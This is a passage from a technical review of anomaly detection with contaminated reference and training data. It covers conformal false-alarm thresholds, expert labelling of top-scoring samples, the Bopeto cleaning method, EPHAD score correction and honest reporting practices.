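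If all 20 outliers had low scores instead, the threshold would be the 50th-highest inlier score, and the false-alarm rate would be 50 in 981, or 5.1%. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) lists low-scoring outliers among the cases in which the rate can exceed its target, along with adversarial contamination and contamination that affects how the score is trained. In all three cases, as long as the reference set is separate from the training data, the excess is limited because at most 50 inliers can be among the top 50 scores. Even with 200 outliers in the reference set, the rate cannot exceed 50 in 801, or 6.2%.

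*LLmFPCA-detect* (2025), which looks for unusual periods in people's writing, guards against this excess by assuming that at most b references are contaminated. In one version of its p-value, the denominator counts only the n − b references that must then be clean. With b = 20, the worst case in the example returns to 5.0%. This correction does not fix the more common problem of a threshold that is already too strict.

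### What a strict threshold costs

When the false-alarm rate is lower, the detector also misses more outliers, especially if the target is below the contamination rate. With a target of 1% in the same example, the threshold is the tenth-highest reference score, which belongs to an outlier. To be flagged, a new outlier of the same kind has to score above at least 11 of the 20 outliers in the reference set, which has a 10 in 21 chance of happening. The detector therefore misses about half of these outliers even if it ranks every one of them above every inlier.

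Users often need a low target false-alarm rate. If 1% of 10,000 new scans are abnormal, a 5% rate produces 495 false alarms for at most 100 real findings, while a 1% rate produces 99 false alarms.

Deleting the highest-scoring reference samples to remove contamination can fail badly when the user guesses the number of outliers wrong. If the user in the example assumes 10% contamination and deletes the top 100 samples, 80 inliers are lost along with the 20 outliers. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm target then becomes the 125th-highest of the original inlier scores, which gives an actual false-alarm rate of 12.7%.

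Bashari and colleagues instead have an expert label a small number of reference samples, here the 50 with the highest scores. The user then removes only the confirmed outliers. The labelled inliers stay because the threshold depends on them. In the example, this removes all 20 outliers and restores a false-alarm rate of 5.0%. The proof requires at most α(n + 1) labels, which is 50 here, but in their experiments the method also stayed within its target with more labels.

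Labelling 50 random samples to build a small clean reference set works less well. About 49 would be inliers, so the smallest possible p-value would be 2%, and no input could be flagged at a target of 1%.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 photographs with a 1% target, averaged over six kinds of outlier. The detector used features from a pretrained classifier, not a generative model. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate, then the detection rate divided by the detection rate with the contaminated reference set.

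| Reference set | 1% contamination | 3% contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 0.8%, 1.00 | 0.5%, 1.00 | 0.4%, 1.00 |
| Top scores deleted without labels | 1.7%, 1.66 | 2.7%, 2.79 | 3.6%, 4.16 |
| Outliers removed using 50 labels | 1.0%, 1.17 | 1.0%, 1.52 | 0.8%, 1.79 |
| Clean | 1.0%, 1.17 | 1.0%, 1.55 | 0.9%, 1.96 |

Deleting the highest-scoring samples seems to detect far more outliers, but it does so by exceeding the false-alarm target. This happened even though the researchers deleted exactly as many samples as there were outliers. Fifty labels recovered nearly all of the lost detections at 3% contamination and about four-fifths at 5%.

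### Cleaning the data before training

Instead of changing the training criterion, a user can clean the training set first. The November 2026 method in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, called Bopeto, works as follows:

1. Train a simple autoencoder for ten iterations only.
2. After each iteration, compute the cosine similarity between every sample and its reconstruction.
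3. For each sample, take the change in similarity from one iteration to the next, then the standard deviation of those changes.
4. Run an isolation forest on these standard deviations and delete the samples it flags.

The method assumes that the similarity of outliers changes more erratically than that of inliers. The changes between successive values have a standard deviation of zero for a sample whose similarity rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and 0.33 for one that goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. The method does not require the user to supply a contamination rate.

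The paper reports an average improvement of 11.2% in F1 score across ten datasets and eight detectors, but the gains differ greatly between detectors. In its main table, cleaning raised the F1 score of local outlier factor, which compares a sample's density with that of its neighbours, by an average of 27 points. The autoencoder, the detector most like the models discussed here, gained 2 points, and its score did not change on five of the ten datasets. The researchers used a fifth of the test data to set thresholds, so a user without labels might not reach the same F1 scores.

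Bopeto kept at least 90% of inliers, but losing up to 10% can be substantial. In a set of 10,000 samples with 2% contamination, it could delete up to 980 inliers to remove 200 outliers. It deletes samples even from clean data, mostly in or near sparse regions, where rare subgroups are likely to be. It also performs poorly when contamination exceeds about 23%.

The reference set should not go through the same cleaning. If cleaning removed the highest-scoring 10% of its inliers, a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate would produce a rate of about 14.5%.

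Donné and colleagues compared several methods that repeatedly clean or reweight the data, and none was best on every dataset. These methods can take a lot of computation, since typical settings required 12 to 50 autoencoders. On the three datasets with labelled faults, READ, a method that learns which samples to select, had the lowest average precision without labels and the highest with labels for 5% of the clean data. The comparison also used labels to choose every method's settings, so the rankings may not hold for users who have no labels.

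### Correcting the scores of a finished model

When retraining is impossible, for example because a supplier delivered the detector as a finished product, the scores themselves can be adjusted. EPHAD, which Patra and Ben Taieb presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, subtracts outside evidence of normality from the OOD score:

adjusted score = s(x) − e(x)/κ

Here e(x) is higher for inputs that look normal to a second source, and the temperature κ sets how much that source counts. (The paper calls the temperature β, but it is unrelated to the robustness parameter.) Suppose an outlier scores 1.0 and an inlier 1.3, so the model ranks them wrongly. If e(x) is 0.2 for the outlier and 0.9 for the inlier, the default κ = 0.5 gives adjusted scores of 0.6 and −0.5, so the outlier now correctly scores higher.

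For images, the evidence comes from CLIP, which compares the picture with written descriptions of normal and defective items. The evidence lies between 0 and 1, so with κ = 0.5 it can change a score by at most 2. That would be negligible next to the gap of nearly 3,000 nats between house numbers and photographs, so likelihood scores need rescaling first.

The table gives AUROCs at 10% contamination for FastFlow, a detector based on a normalizing flow. The last four datasets contain industrial photographs, and their test sets also included the contaminating images.

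| Dataset | FastFlow alone | CLIP alone | EPHAD, κ = 0.5 | EPHAD, automatic κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.9% | 98.6% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7% | 95.6% | 93.5% | 92.1% |
| MVTec | 84.2% | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| VisA | 77.8% | 74.5% | 80.3% | 80.7% |
| MPDD | 71.9% | 60.0% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| RealIAD | 82.0% | 65.7% | 77.2% | 81.1% |

On CIFAR-10, CLIP alone did better than the combination, despite the combination's 34-point gain. The combination beat both of its parts only on MVTec and VisA. On MPDD and RealIAD, CLIP was much weaker than FastFlow, and adding it lowered the scores. The drop can be larger on tabular data. When local outlier factor supplied the evidence for an isolation forest on the Pendigits dataset, the AUROC fell from 81.9% to 55.6%.

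The automatic version is supposed to choose κ without labels, by giving more weight to whichever source is more confident. It measures confidence by the entropy of probabilities calculated from each score's rank in the test set. But without ties, any two sources have the same set of ranks and therefore the same entropy, so the published formula always gives κ close to 1. Some of the tabular results don't fit a fixed value of 1, so the code may do something the formula omits. A user should choose κ by testing values on a few labelled inputs, and recalculate the conformal threshold from adjusted reference scores.

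### Symptoms, causes and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Detection is poor even after training on checked inliers | The score or decoder fails on clean data | Change the score, decoder or input features |
| The clean baseline is good, but training on unchecked data lowers it sharply | Contamination | Try a robust criterion or clean the training set |
| AUROC is well below 50% | Outliers are simpler than inliers | Avoid loss-based weights, remove simple outliers separately or add outside evidence |
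| Outliers appear among generated samples | The criterion is too weak, or the model has too much capacity | Strengthen it, stop earlier or use a smaller model |
| Influence weights are all nearly equal | The criterion has almost no effect | Check pixel scaling and the decoder's variance |
| Every input gives the same reconstruction | The criterion is too strong for the image size | Reduce β or the trimming rate |
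| A legitimate subgroup causes many false alarms or disappears from generated samples | Lost inliers | Weaken the criterion or fix the weights of known members |
| Different seeds flag different samples | Unstable training | Average several runs and have an expert check the disputed samples |
| Checked inliers cause fewer false alarms than the target, and detections are few | Outliers in the reference set | Label the highest-scoring reference samples |
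| Checked inliers cause more false alarms than the target | The reference set overlaps the training set, has lost inliers to trimming or is out of date | Collect a new, separate reference set |

### What a report should contain

Researchers who claim that a detector withstands contamination need to report at least three results. The first is a clean baseline for the same model and score. The second is performance at several contamination rates, including zero, because a method that helps at 10% may hurt at 1%. The third is performance on test outliers unlike those in the training set. They should also describe how the contaminating samples are distributed, since Donné and colleagues found that the contamination rate alone did not predict the damage.

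These results mean little if labels influenced the tuning without the reader knowing. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) measured the effect on 12 detectors of anomalous graphs. Using test labels to decide when to stop training improved every detector by at least 2 points over two other stopping rules. Reporting the best of three seeds instead of their mean added 2.6 points on average. Many claimed gains from robust training are no larger than that, so a report should give the mean and spread over all seeds and state which decisions used labels.
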